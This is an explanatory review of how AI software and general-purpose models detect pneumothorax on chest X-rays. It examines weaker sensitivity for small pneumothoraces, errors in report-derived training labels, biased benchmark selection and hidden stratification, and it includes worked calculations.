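Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, used CT to test CXR-AID, a commercial Fujifilm product. They searched two years of records at the University of Tokyo Hospital for emergency and intensive care patients who had a CT scan and an X-ray taken lying down within six hours of each other. The median gap was 52 minutes in patients with a pneumothorax. They counted each side of the chest separately and excluded 22 sides in which doctors had inserted a drain between the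 two examinations, leaving 114 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without.

A pneumothorax counted as large if its widest pocket of air on CT exceeded 35 mm. The sensitivities below allow for the fact that some patients contributed several images:

| Group | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All pneumothoraces | 61.0% | 50.6% to 70.4% |
| Large (over 35 mm) | 97.4% | 83.6% to 99.6% |
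| Small (35 mm or less) | 44.9% | 33.3% to 57.1% |
| Air in the upper lung zone | 69.5% | 59.3% to 78.1% |
| Air in the lower lung zone | 37.5% | 27.3% to 48.8% |

The software missed 38 pneumothoraces, and only one of them was large, a walled-off pocket 38 mm wide. The overall figure of 61.0% therefore depends heavily on how many of a hospital's cases are small.

Detection depended on where the air was as well as on the size of the pneumothorax. At least half of the missed pneumothoraces had no measurable gap at the top of the chest, where a pleural line is most likely to appear. In a model that included several factors, each extra 10 mm of air at the top multiplied the odds of detection by 4.29, compared with 1.29 for each extra 10 mm at the base. For a pneumothorax with a 40% chance of detection, another 10 mm of air at the top would raise the chance to about 74%, and another 10 mm at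 the base would raise it to about 46%. Rotation of the patient on the detector would lower the 40% chance to about 10%, but only 15 of the 114 affected sides came from rotated images and the estimate is imprecise.

Chest drains were present with 45% of the pneumothoraces the software detected and 42% of those it missed, which is some evidence that the software did not rely on drains to detect them.

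Specificity was 94.3%. Of the 19 false alarms, 10 came from skin folds and 4 from emphysema with large air spaces, where a thin wall can look like a pleural line. External devices and air under the skin caused two each, and one followed chest surgery. This count depends partly on judgement, because CXR-AID highlights suspected nodules, consolidation and pneumothorax in the same way, without a label, and two specialists had to decide which highlights were false alarms for pneumothorax.

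### Doctors with and without the software

Nakamura's team also asked three specialists and three residents in intensive care to read the X-rays, first without the software and then immediately again with its heatmap:

| Readers and measure | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Residents, sensitivity for all pneumothoraces | 46.8% | 57.3% |
| Residents, sensitivity for large ones | 71.4% | 88.9% |
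| Residents, specificity | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Specialists, sensitivity for all pneumothoraces | 65.6% | 68.0% |
| Specialists, sensitivity for large ones | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Specialists, specificity | 90.9% | 95.6% |

The residents' gains in sensitivity and the specialists' gain in specificity were statistically significant. Neither group improved significantly on small pneumothoraces, the cases where they most needed help. Because every reader saw the heatmap straight after the first reading, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the image twice.

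The unaided specialists found almost all the large pneumothoraces but only 65.6% overall, so they must have missed many of the small ones. Other reader studies have found the same pattern. In *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 18 readers, from newly qualified radiographers to consultant radiologists, assess 125 X-rays with and without a different commercial product. The odds of a correct reading were about a third as high for a small pneumothorax (under 2 cm) as for a large one, and readers were also less accurate on portable images. Skin folds had no significant effect on the readers. This is consistent with the Tokyo result, which concerned the software's false alarms, because a reader who recognises a skin fold can overrule a heatmap.

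Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, showed 20 upright X-rays to 231 emergency physicians in Türkiye. CT had confirmed every diagnosis, and five of the images showed what the researchers considered a subtle pneumothorax. The physicians recognised it in 54.8% of readings, answered "no pneumothorax" in 29%, and were unsure in the rest. In 85.0% of readings, they either had already recognised the pneumothorax or would order a CT scan after a software alert. The researchers used only images on which the software had been right, so the study did not measure how often physicians would receive a correct alert.

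### When even the outline is uncertain

Pneumothoraces are hardest to detect on portable X-rays of patients lying down. In *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (2023), Wang, Lin and colleagues trained two systems on 1,571 such images from National Taiwan University Hospital and tested them on 1,071 from the following year. They excluded every image with a chest drain. Emergency physicians marked the area of each pneumothorax, and an experienced chest physician reviewed the marks. The team divided the cases into thirds by marked area.

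One system drew boxes around suspected air and the other outlined it pixel by pixel. Both became less sensitive as the marked area shrank:

| Size of pneumothorax | Sensitivity, box system | Sensitivity, outline system | Agreement between two annotators, outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 94.6% | 100% | 0.756 |
| Medium | 76.3% | 96.7% | 0.639 |
| Small | 40.7% | 83.3% | 0.616 |

Part of the gap between the systems comes from their thresholds, since specificity was 99.1% for the box system and 92.6% for the outline system. Thresholds alone do not explain the decline with size, because the box system's AUROC also fell from 0.997 for large pneumothoraces to 0.886 for small ones, and its average precision fell from 0.950 to 0.478. The test set had nearly the same number of each, 44 and 47, so prevalence cannot explain the drop.

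The last column is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that do not overlap. Annotators agreed less on small cases, partly because the same error in position lowers the coefficient more when the outlines are narrow. If two people draw strips 20 mm wide and one is 5 mm out of place, the overlap is 15 mm wide and the coefficient is 0.75. With strips 8 mm wide, the same error reduces the overlap to 3 mm and the coefficient to 0.375. When annotators used boxes, agreement was 0.767 for large cases and about 0.68 for both medium and small ones. The software's agreement with the reviewed marks fell further, to 0.574 for the box system on small cases.

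The 83.3% sensitivity for small pneumothoraces in the Taiwanese study and the 44.9% in the Tokyo study were measured on different kinds of cases. The Taiwanese team selected its positive candidates from reports that mentioned a pneumothorax and did not use CT as the reference, so a pneumothorax that no radiologist saw on the X-ray could hardly have entered the test. The radiology reports' 97.5% sensitivity for small cases in the Taiwanese study is therefore a poor measure of how many small pneumothoraces radiologists miss.

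### General-purpose models

Some doctors upload X-rays to general chatbots. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 on 380 upright X-rays of children in *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs*. This is a different team from the one that studied portable images. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and two radiologists had confirmed each diagnosis from the image. The researchers excluded children with other lung disease or visible devices, which made the task easier than ordinary practice.

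The researchers tried three prompts. One asked whether a pneumothorax was present. The other two told the model that it was an experienced children's radiologist, and one of them also specified an emergency department setting. Specificity was between 96% and 98% and sensitivity between 57% and 61%, with no significant difference between prompts.

The results by size depend on which definition of "small" the reader uses:

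| Definition of a small pneumothorax | Sensitivity, small | Sensitivity, large |
|---|---|---|
| American: under 3 cm at the top of the chest | 18% to 22% | 75% to 79% |
| British: under 2 cm at the level of the hilum | 41% to 46% | 85% to 88% |

The images and answers are the same in both rows. Judging from the overall sensitivities, about a third of the children had a small pneumothorax by the American rule and nearly two thirds by the British one. The British "small" group therefore includes many children with a wide cap of air at the top of the lung, and the model found these cases more often.

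The team repeated the plain prompt on 31 December 2025, when the interface used ChatGPT-5.2, and found no significant change. Both versions date from 2025, so these results do not show how well later models detect small pneumothoraces.

More recently, Günsoy, Aykut and colleagues (2026), in *Chest X-Ray evaluation using GPT for tube thoracostomy or conservative care*, gave a GPT model X-rays of adults with a spontaneous pneumothorax and asked it to estimate the pneumothorax's depth and recommend treatment. Cırıl and colleagues report that the depth estimates agreed closely with radiologists' measurements (an intraclass correlation of 0.893, where 1 is perfect agreement) and that the model predicted the initial treatment with 90.1% accuracy. Every patient had a confirmed pneumothorax, so the study doesn't measure how many the model would have missed.

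### Small findings in general

The pattern also holds for findings other than pneumothorax. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ten published models on 466,135 X-rays in 12 datasets from six countries. For nine of the models, they could set the threshold for each finding to catch 95% of true cases and then measure specificity, which reflects how a hospital might use software to rule out disease.

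They had sorted the findings in advance by the area each usually occupies. Focal findings, such as nodules and fractures, are small. Regional findings fill a recognisable part of the chest, and diffuse findings, such as fluid throughout the lungs, affect much of the image. Average specificity was 0.15 for focal findings, 0.23 for regional ones and 0.34 for diffuse ones. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a given finding, the software would wrongly flag about 808 of the other 950 at a specificity of 0.15, and about 627 at 0.34.

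The ordering held for seven of the nine models. But Xu's team classed all pneumothoraces together as regional, so the benchmark does not give a separate figure for small ones. The classification is also a judgement about typical appearance, and a sliver of air at the top of the lung has more in common with a fracture than with pneumonia, another regional finding.

Specificity at 95% sensitivity is a strict measure, and wrong labels lower it further. Suppose 10% of the images labelled positive do not show the finding and get scores similar to those of healthy images. Even if the software ranks every genuine case first, it must flag half of the mislabelled images to reach 95% sensitivity. It would then also flag about half of all healthy images, so its specificity could not exceed about 0.5. If labels for focal findings are less reliable, some of the gap between 0.15 and 0.34 comes from the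 labels rather than from how visible the findings are.

### Rare and subtle are different problems

Unlike faintness, the rarity of a finding depends on the dataset. In the multinational benchmark, pneumothorax appeared in 5.3% of images on average but in fewer than 1% in three of the ten datasets that had a label for it.

The CXR-LT 2026 results help separate the effects of rarity and subtlety. The table sorts five findings by their number of examinations in PadChest, the source of the training images, and by how they usually look. Each entry gives the winning team's average precision and the range across six teams.

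| | Usually easy to recognise | Often faint or easy to confuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Over 1,000 examinations** | Pleural effusion (8,593): 0.820, range 0.586 to 0.823 | Bronchiectasis (1,588): 0.155, range 0.096 to 0.182; mass (1,026): 0.129, range 0.029 to 0.129 |
| **Under 500 examinations** | Azygos lobe (327): 0.946, range 0.012 to 0.958 | Pneumothorax (411): 0.608, range 0.013 to 0.689 |

Bronchiectasis, a permanent widening of the airways, has almost five times as many examinations as azygos lobe, and mass has three times as many. The winner and most other teams still scored far lower on both than on azygos lobe. Three teams scored about 0.9 or more on azygos lobe with only a few hundred examples. An azygos lobe appears as a thin line, like the edge of a pneumothorax, but the line always curves down from the top of the right lung to a small teardrop shadow. A network needs fewer examples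 of a finding that looks nearly the same in every patient. However, two teams scored below 0.02 on azygos lobe, so a distinctive appearance does not guarantee that a network will learn the finding.

These comparisons have limits. The right-hand column is based on general radiological knowledge, not on a test of how well readers see these images. A mass is more than 3 cm wide, so its low score may be due less to faintness than to confusion between masses, nodules and patches of infection. Label quality may also differ, because radiologists do not always mention a harmless variant such as an azygos lobe. The test numbers are small too. *PadChest-GR* (2024), from which the organisers drew their development and test images, has 52 images with bronchiectasis and 24 with a mass, and only some of those reached the test set. The scores show that the number of examples cannot explain performance by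 itself, but they do not measure how much visibility contributes.

### Do too few training examples cause the misses?

The lower sensitivity for small pneumothoraces in the Tokyo figures could come from too few training examples, from signs that are hard to see, or from both. Networks perform worse with fewer positive images, and labels without sizes do not show how many small cases a training set contains. But one would expect hard-to-see signs to lower sensitivity even if examples were plentiful. Specialists also miss small pneumothoraces, and some that are clear on CT, called occult pneumothoraces, leave no visible sign on the X-ray.

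The portable-image study is some evidence that small pneumothoraces are not missed simply because training sets contain fewer of them. Wang and colleagues divided their cases into thirds by size, so the training set had 164 large, 162 medium and 164 small pneumothoraces, yet the systems missed small ones most often. There may still have been too few small cases, since a faint finding with many possible positions probably takes more examples to learn than an obvious one.

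ChatGPT-5 is also worse at detecting smaller pneumothoraces. The researchers who tested it attribute this to the difficulty of small, low-contrast findings, since conventional detection software shows the same decline. But both kinds of system may have learned from too few small pneumothoraces, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many were in ChatGPT-5's training data.

A convincing test would vary the number of small pneumothoraces in the training data and hold everything else constant, including set size, image resolution and label quality. Researchers could train the same network on separate sets containing, say, 0, 200, 800 and 3,200 small cases. They would also need comparison sets with the same numbers of additional large pneumothoraces, to check that any benefit came from the small cases and not just from more positives. They would then test every version on the same CT-confirmed images,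 with thresholds set to give equal specificity. If sensitivity for small cases rose with the number of small training examples, and rose less with additional large ones, scarcity would be part of the cause. Repeating the experiment at 224 and 1,024 pixels would show whether shrinking the images had removed the signs of small pneumothoraces.

The test set would have to be larger than Tokyo's. If the two versions are tested on separate sets of patients, each set needs about 390 small pneumothoraces for the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 45% and 55% sensitivity. Fewer will do if both versions read the same images, but a few dozen still leave wide uncertainty, as in Tokyo, where the confidence interval for small cases ran from 33.3% to 57.1%.

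Researchers would also need to know how many of the test cases a person could have found. Radiologists could read the X-rays first without CT and then with the CT beside them, and record whether each pneumothorax was visible the first time, visible only in hindsight or not visible at all. Cases in the last group may be impossible for any radiologist to find, though software could in principle detect differences in shade that people cannot. Better training could most plausibly help the software find the cases that it missed but radiologists found at the first reading. If it still missed them after training on more small pneumothoraces, the cause would more likely be the image size, the labels or the design of the network.

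## Labels that miss or merge the subtle cases

A hospital archive may hold many small pneumothoraces that contribute nothing to training because their labels are wrong or too coarse. Most public chest X-ray datasets take their labels from radiology reports, and these labels are least reliable for faint findings. The radiologist may overlook a small pneumothorax or leave it out of the report, and the software that extracts the labels may misclassify cautious wording. A yes-or-no label also omits the size and position, even when the radiologist wrote them down.

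### How software turns a report into labels

The CheXpert labelling program, which the MIMIC-CXR team also used, is typical. It reads only the Impression, the summary of a report, and skips the longer description called Findings. It looks for phrases that radiologists listed for each label, then uses the surrounding words to class each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. One positive mention makes the label positive. If there are no positive mentions, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain. If none of the label's phrases occur, the label stays blank.

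The order in which a labeling program applies its rules can change the label. In an example from Irvin and colleagues, a simple rule would class "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative because "exclude" comes before the finding. Their program checks for "cannot exclude" first and marks the case as uncertain.

Garbin and colleagues list the results for pneumothorax in the 223,414 CheXpert training images:

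| Code in the file | Meaning | Images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Radiologist reported a pneumothorax | 19,448 (8.7%) |
| 0 | Radiologist ruled it out | 56,341 (25.2%) |
| −1 | Radiologist was unsure, or the wording was ambiguous | 3,145 (1.4%) |
| Blank | No mention | 144,480 (64.7%) |

Developers usually count blanks as negatives, so about 72% of the resulting negative labels mean only that the Impression did not mention a pneumothorax. Most of these labels are probably correct, because most patients do not have a pneumothorax, but they also include the overlooked cases.

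### Findings that never reach the report

The intensive care specialists in the Tokyo study missed about a third of the pneumothoraces that CT had shown. If equally accurate readers wrote the reports for a training set, about a third of its pneumothoraces would be labeled negative, and most of those would be small.

Radiologists also leave out things they have seen. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compared labels that one group of radiologists gave 1,000 X-ray studies from the images with labels that another group gave the same studies from the reports. The reports mentioned 63% of the consolidations (areas of lung filled with fluid or pus) that the first group had marked, 43% of the devices and foreign bodies, and 11% of the enlarged hearts. Most disagreements were over findings that needed no action, such as signs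 of ongoing treatment or anything unchanged since the last X-ray.

Few radiologists would leave out a new pneumothorax, but they might not repeat one that the ward already knows about. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, mentions reports that state only "no change compared to previous". Software that extracts labels from reports finds no pneumothorax in such a sentence, so a patient with a small pneumothorax and daily X-rays could contribute one image labeled positive and several nearly identical ones labeled negative.

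Report labels can also be positive for findings that readers do not see on the image. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared report labels with image labels for 500 CheXpert studies. In 65 of them, the report label was positive for pleural effusion and the image label was negative. Often the radiologist had seen an earlier X-ray and described a "trace residual" effusion that readers without that history did not consider visible. A "tiny residual pneumothorax" could get a positive label in the same way.

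The number of positive cases depends on which section of the report is labelled. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) labelled the Findings and Impressions of 735 MIMIC-CXR reports separately, and found 23 pneumothoraces in the Findings and 13 in the Impressions. Two radiologists looked only at the images; one marked 15 pneumothoraces and the other 13.

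### Hedged wording and uncertain labels

A labelling program should mark "possible tiny apical pneumothorax" (one at the top of the lung) as uncertain, but a poor one marks it as simply positive or negative. Irvin and colleagues tested their program and the one used for ChestX-ray14 on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. Both recognised nearly every mention of pneumothorax, with F1 scores of 1.000 and 0.993, and both handled negation well. On uncertain mentions, their program scored 0.762 and the ChestX-ray14 program scored 0.167. *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset* (Truhn, Geiger and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 55% of chest imaging reports contain at least one expression of uncertainty.

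When a case is labeled uncertain, someone still has to choose how to use it in training. CheXpert has 2,663 studies with an uncertain pneumothorax label. If half of these were real, counting them all as negative would mislabel about 1,330 pneumothoraces, and counting them all as positive would add about 1,330 false ones. Leaving them out avoids both errors but removes the cases that radiologists found hardest to judge, which probably include many small pneumothoraces.

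The Stanford experiments compared the options on five findings other than pneumothorax, so they do not show which is best for pneumothorax. For atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung), counting uncertain cases as positive gave an AUROC of 0.858 and counting them as negative gave 0.811. For consolidation, counting them as negative scored higher, at 0.932 compared with 0.899. The confidence intervals overlapped in both comparisons.

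### Merged labels and findings with no label

Radiologists often record how large a pneumothorax is. For *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, researchers collected positive cases by searching eleven years of reports for phrases such as "trace pneumothorax" and "large pneumothorax". CheXpert labels both as 1, so the label doesn't record the difference in size.

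Labelling software can also merge different conditions that share a word. When Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked at ChestX-ray14 images labelled "emphysema", 86% showed subcutaneous emphysema (air under the skin) rather than the lung disease.

Some abnormalities have no label in CheXpert, which has 12 labels for abnormalities, one for support devices and one called "No Finding". Its labeling program checks a longer list of diseases before it assigns "No Finding". If a report mentions only a disease that is on the longer list but not among the 12, the image gets neither a disease label nor "No Finding". Once the developer converts blanks to zeros, every label for that image is zero. The network cannot learn the disease from the image, and the zeros can be mistaken for a healthy chest.

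### What missing labels do to the scores

If 1,000 training images look the same to a network, each with the same faint line, and 700 of these patients have a pneumothorax, the true probability is 70%. If radiologists missed or left out 40% of the 700 cases, only 420 images have a positive label. A perfect learner's scores match the share of positive labels, so it would give these images 0.42 rather than 0.70.

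In general, if *p* is the true probability and *r* is the share of such cases labelled negative, a perfect learner's score is (1 − *r*) × *p*, assuming no healthy image is labelled positive. If a share *f* of healthy images is labelled positive, the score is (1 − *r*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). With *f* at 1%, the score in the example rises only from 0.420 to 0.423.

Collecting more images with the same labelling does not help, because *r* stays the same. The score for a small pneumothorax cannot exceed 1 − *r*, or 0.6 in the example, however clear the image. If radiologists recorded fewer than half of the small cases, no small case would pass a threshold of 0.5.

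Missing labels can also cause a model to rank images in the wrong order. Suppose *r* is only 5% for large pneumothoraces, and another image has an even chance of showing a large one. That image scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and ranks above the faint line at 0.42, although the patient with the faint line is more likely to have a pneumothorax. A threshold of 0.4 would catch both but raise more false alarms. Dividing each score by 1 − *r* would restore the order, but the developer would have to know *r* for each kind of image. Estimating it requires radiologists to read images again, an expense that report-derived labels were supposed to avoid.

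### How the same errors hide the failure in testing

If the test labels also come from reports, the test may not reveal any of this. For example, a test set might contain 100 large and 100 small pneumothoraces, with reports that mention 95 of the large ones and 60 of the small ones. The software might detect 95 large and 40 small ones, all of them among the reported cases.

| | Measured against the truth | Measured against report-derived labels |
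|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces in the test | 200 | 155 |
| Detected | 135 | 135 |
| Sensitivity, all sizes | 67.5% | 87.1% |
| Sensitivity, small | 40.0% | 66.7% |

This is the extreme case. If the software's misses were unrelated to the radiologists', measured sensitivity would be about 74%, which is still too high because large findings are overrepresented among the labelled cases.

Now suppose a better version also detects 20 of the unreported small cases. Its true sensitivity rises to 77.5%, but its measured sensitivity stays at 87.1% and the 20 new detections count as false alarms, so it scores worse than the original.

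The choice of test labels can change how models rank. Fytas and colleagues scored a large group of published and retrained models against both image labels and report labels for 650 studies from Cambridge. The model that ranked first for consolidation on the image labels ranked thirteenth on the report labels. For pleural effusion, where the two kinds of label agreed most, the rankings hardly changed.

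### How often the labels are wrong

Researchers have used different measures to check report-derived labels. Oakden-Rayner reviewed 50 ChestX-ray14 images for each label and counted how many plausibly showed the finding. Jain's team calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The team's kappa ranges depend on whether uncertain report labels count as agreement or disagreement. Olatunji's figures are the share of findings seen on the image that the reports also mentioned.

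| Finding | Positive labels confirmed on the image (Oakden-Rayner) | Kappa, reports and images (Jain and colleagues) | Image findings also in reports (Olatunji and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 90% | Not calculated | Not tested |
| Pleural effusion | 74% | 0.51 to 0.61 | Not tested |
| Atelectasis | 80% | −0.01 to 0.46 | Not tested |
| Consolidation | 80% | Not calculated | 63% |
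| Enlarged heart | 70% | 0.29 to 0.34 | 11% |

The 90% figure for pneumothorax in this table depends on chest drains. About 80% of the positive images had a drain, often with no other sign of pneumothorax, and only 60% of the labels were right among images without one. If the 50 images had the same mix, the 60% is based on about ten images, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 26% to 88%. *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays* did not rely on ChestX-ray14's pneumothorax labels alone. Two emergency specialists reviewed the labelled images in random order and selected 1,000 that really showed a pneumothorax.

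Re-reading the images labeled positive cannot show how many cases the labels missed. Searching for reports that a radiologist later amended can find some of those cases, but only where somebody noticed the mistake. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* searched databases of 13 million reports and found 3,469 chest X-ray reports with such an addendum.

The Cambridge study checked report labels and image labels against each other for 12 findings. The report label was negative for 59% of the 794 positive image labels, and the image label was negative for 40% of the 618 positive report labels. Common findings make up most of both totals. After a senior radiologist had settled disagreements, only four of the 650 images had a definite pneumothorax and another six remained uncertain, which is too few to estimate an error rate for that finding.

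None of these checks separates small pneumothoraces from large ones. The closest evidence is one of Jain's examples, in which the report described a "possible small right pleural effusion", the image readers marked effusion as absent, and a reviewing radiologist called it borderline.

### Reading the images again

The obvious remedy is to have radiologists label the images, and a modest number of their labels can be more useful than many from software. Truhn and colleagues cite a study in which a network trained on a tenth of a set of 216,431 X-rays, using new labels from a radiologist, outperformed one trained on the whole set with software labels. Radiologists can also record more than whether a finding is present. For *Utilizing ChatGPT for Curriculum Learning*, three radiologists each recorded whether there was a pneumothorax, whether it reached 3 cm and which lobe it was in, and the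 majority answer was used.

Majority voting can lower the chance that a faint finding is labeled. If each of three radiologists independently has a 40% chance of seeing a certain pneumothorax, the chance that at least two see it is 35%. With five radiologists and a majority of three, it falls to 32%. Counting an image as positive when any of three readers marks it raises the chance to 78%, but if each reader wrongly marks 5% of healthy images, about 14% of healthy images also get a positive label. In the Cambridge data, a rule that accepted either reader's positive label for atelectasis agreed well with the senior radiologist's decisions (a kappa of about 0.90), while a rule that required both readers to agree matched them poorly (0.21).

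Earlier images and medical history can settle some doubtful cases. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* used them to label very small pneumothoraces in patients lying down. Such labels are more likely to be correct, but they may depend on information that the X-ray does not contain.

CT is more reliable still, but few patients have a scan at nearly the same time as the X-ray, so the Tokyo study had only a small number of cases. CT also detects occult pneumothoraces, which are not visible on the X-ray. Labelling those X-rays positive is correct for the patient, but it gives a network no visible sign to learn from. A dataset with CT labels would therefore be more useful if it also recorded whether a radiologist could see the pneumothorax on the X-ray.

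### Better reading of the reports

Language models can handle hedges and unusual phrasing in radiology reports better than fixed rules can, and they can extract a finding's size and position when the report gives them, but they cannot recover a pneumothorax that the radiologist never mentioned.

VisualCheXbert partly overcomes this limit. Jain and colleagues trained this language model to predict, from the text of a report, what an image classifier would find on the X-ray. It can therefore predict an enlarged heart that the radiologist did not mention, using the rest of the report. Its labels agreed with radiologists reading the images better than the CheXpert program's did, by 0.14 in average F1 score, and better than the labels of radiologists who read only the reports. The method works for conditions that tend to accompany others. An isolated small pneumothorax probably leaves few clues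 elsewhere in the report, and any blind spot in the image classifier passes into the labels.

### Boxes in PadChest-GR

Location boxes show where a finding is on the image. *PadChest-GR* contains 4,555 studies from the physician-labelled part of PadChest. Of these, 3,099 are abnormal, and about 88% of the findings in them have boxes. GPT-4 split each report into sentences with one finding each. Fourteen radiologists then checked the abnormal studies, and two of them independently drew boxes for each positive finding they could localise. Three senior radiologists decided on the 989 studies that the first two reviewers did not agree to accept.

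The boxes are approximate. When two radiologists boxed the same finding, the median overlap was 0.530, calculated as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Two boxes of equal size with that score share about 69% of their area. Agreement tends to be worse for small findings, as the Taiwanese study found for pneumothorax.

Careful checking also did not add cases that the reports had missed. If reviewers found a problem with the list of findings, the team dropped the study instead of correcting it. The reviewers could not adjust brightness and contrast, and the images had fewer shades of grey than the originals, which makes small pneumothoraces harder to see. The dataset has ten images labelled pneumothorax, with eight boxes. Pneumothorax was too uncommon for its own category and went into "Other", so the sampling did not secure more examples of it.

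### Grades in TAIX-Ray

Truhn and colleagues needed almost no text extraction for TAIX-Ray, a set of 215,381 bedside X-rays of 47,724 intensive care patients in Aachen, Germany. Radiologists there had routinely filled in a form with fixed items for 14 years. They graded pleural effusion, atelectasis, lung opacities (areas that look whiter than normal) and congestion as none, questionable, mild, moderate or severe. Heart size had its own scale.

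The grades record doubt and severity, which a yes-or-no label omits. For left-sided effusion, radiologists chose "questionable" on 14.4% of all images and "severe" on 0.2%, so a developer can test the doubtful and the obvious cases separately. Grading adds no work at the time of reading, but a hospital has to adopt the form years before it can have such a dataset. Only one radiologist graded each image, so developers can't check the faint cases against a second opinion.

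The TAIX-Ray form has no item for pneumothorax. Radiologists could add a comment, but the team removed all free text to protect patients' privacy. A patient whose only abnormality was a small pneumothorax would therefore appear in the dataset with normal grades on every item.

### A benchmark checked by 17 radiologists

For testing, a small set with reliable labels may be more useful than a large one with doubtful labels. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) built such a set for the Radiological Society of North America, described in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. GPT-4o extracted the abnormal findings from 13,735 unpublished reports, and a second language model matched them to 12 labels, including pneumothorax. The team chose 1,000 studies that together covered every label. Seventeen chest radiologists from ten institutions took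 part, with three judging each study from the image and the suggested labels, without the report.

The radiologists could choose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree". In 619 of the 1,000 studies, at least two of the three did not fully agree with the suggested labels. From the other 381, the team chose 200, giving priority to less common findings and to patients with several findings. It published 100 and held back 100 for independent testing of models.

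The selection favours rare and complex cases but tends to exclude subtle ones. A study needed two votes of "Agree All" to qualify, and radiologists were instructed to choose "Agree Mostly" when a finding was faint or open to interpretation. A study with a pneumothorax that the original radiologist had missed was also unlikely to qualify, because a reader who spotted it would have found the suggested labels incomplete. Some faint cases may have been included, since the radiologists did not use the categories consistently. But a model could do well on these 200 studies and still miss most small pneumothoraces.

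## Subgroups hidden inside one label

Software can score well on pneumothorax overall and still miss most cases of one kind. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). It arises when one label covers several kinds of case that the dataset does not distinguish, and a good overall score hides poor performance on one of them.

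Class imbalance is easier to notice than imbalance within a class, because anyone can count the labels. A dataset with 5,000 pneumothorax images and 5,000 others has balanced classes, but 4,500 of the pneumothoraces may be large and only 500 small. Class weights do not correct this. They multiply the loss of every pneumothorax image by the same number, so the large cases together still count for nine times as much as the small ones.

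Epidemiologists have long known about a related problem, spectrum effects, in which a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on which patients take it. Tests usually do better on advanced disease than on early disease. This can happen with a simple blood test, and even when doctors know exactly how ill each patient is. In hidden stratification, the labels do not record the subgroup, so measuring the difference in accuracy takes further work. Training can also create or widen the difference, because a network given a single label can lower its loss most quickly by getting the common, easy cases right.

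### How the case mix sets the overall score

The software in the Tokyo study detected 97.4% of large pneumothoraces and 44.9% of small ones. Its overall sensitivity is the average of these two figures, weighted by how many cases of each size the test contains:

| Share of cases that are large | Calculation | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Four fifths | 0.8 × 97.4 + 0.2 × 44.9 | 86.9% |
| Half | 0.5 × 97.4 + 0.5 × 44.9 | 71.2% |
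| One fifth | 0.2 × 97.4 + 0.8 × 44.9 | 55.4% |

The software is the same in all three rows. The 61.0% the Tokyo team reported corresponds to a test in which about three cases in ten were large.

A change in the mix of large and small cases can also hide an improvement. If the developer raises sensitivity for small cases from 44.9% to 55%, leaves sensitivity for large cases unchanged, and tests the new version at a hospital where 60% of the cases are large instead of 80%, overall sensitivity falls from 86.9% to 80.4%.

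The AUROC works the same way. If all the positive images are compared with the same negatives, the overall AUROC is the average of the subgroup AUROCs, weighted by subgroup size. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.97 on 90% of the positive images and 0.60 on the rest has an overall AUROC of 0.93, which most readers would consider good.

### Four causes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four reasons why a model might perform poorly on a subgroup: the subgroup has few examples, its labels are often wrong, its features are hard to see, or it lacks a misleading feature that usually accompanies the label. They tested these explanations on datasets that already had subgroup labels or to which a radiologist could add them.

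The first experiment used CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad classes, each split into five equal subclasses. The researchers trained a network on the broad labels only, then measured its accuracy within each subclass. The worst subclass could score more than 30 percentage points below its class average. To check whether these gaps were due to chance, they shuffled the subclass names within each class, and the variation between subclasses fell by 66% on average.

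They then damaged the training data for two subclasses. In one version they removed three quarters of the subclass's images, and in the other they mislabeled a quarter of its images.

| Training data | Dolphins | All marine mammals | Mountains | All images in the mountain class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| Three quarters of the subclass removed | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
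| A quarter of the subclass mislabelled | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

Removing the images lowered the subclass scores by 14 and 19 points, but the broad class scores by only 4 and 5. Dolphins make up a fifth of their class, so their 14-point loss explains about 3 of the class's 4 points. If dolphins were one image in 50, the same loss would lower the class score by about 0.3 points, which nobody would notice. The experiment altered only two subclasses, so these losses illustrate the effect but are not general estimates of its size.

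The second test used X-rays of hip fractures from Adelaide. A network trained on them had an AUROC of 0.994 and detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist had classed as subtle and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which cross the narrow neck of the thigh bone. These rates imply that the network missed about 12 fractures, about four of them subtle, although subtle fractures made up only 6% of the total. The subgroups differed significantly from the full set in sensitivity at the threshold in use but not in AUROC, so a team that reported only AUROCs could have missed the gap.

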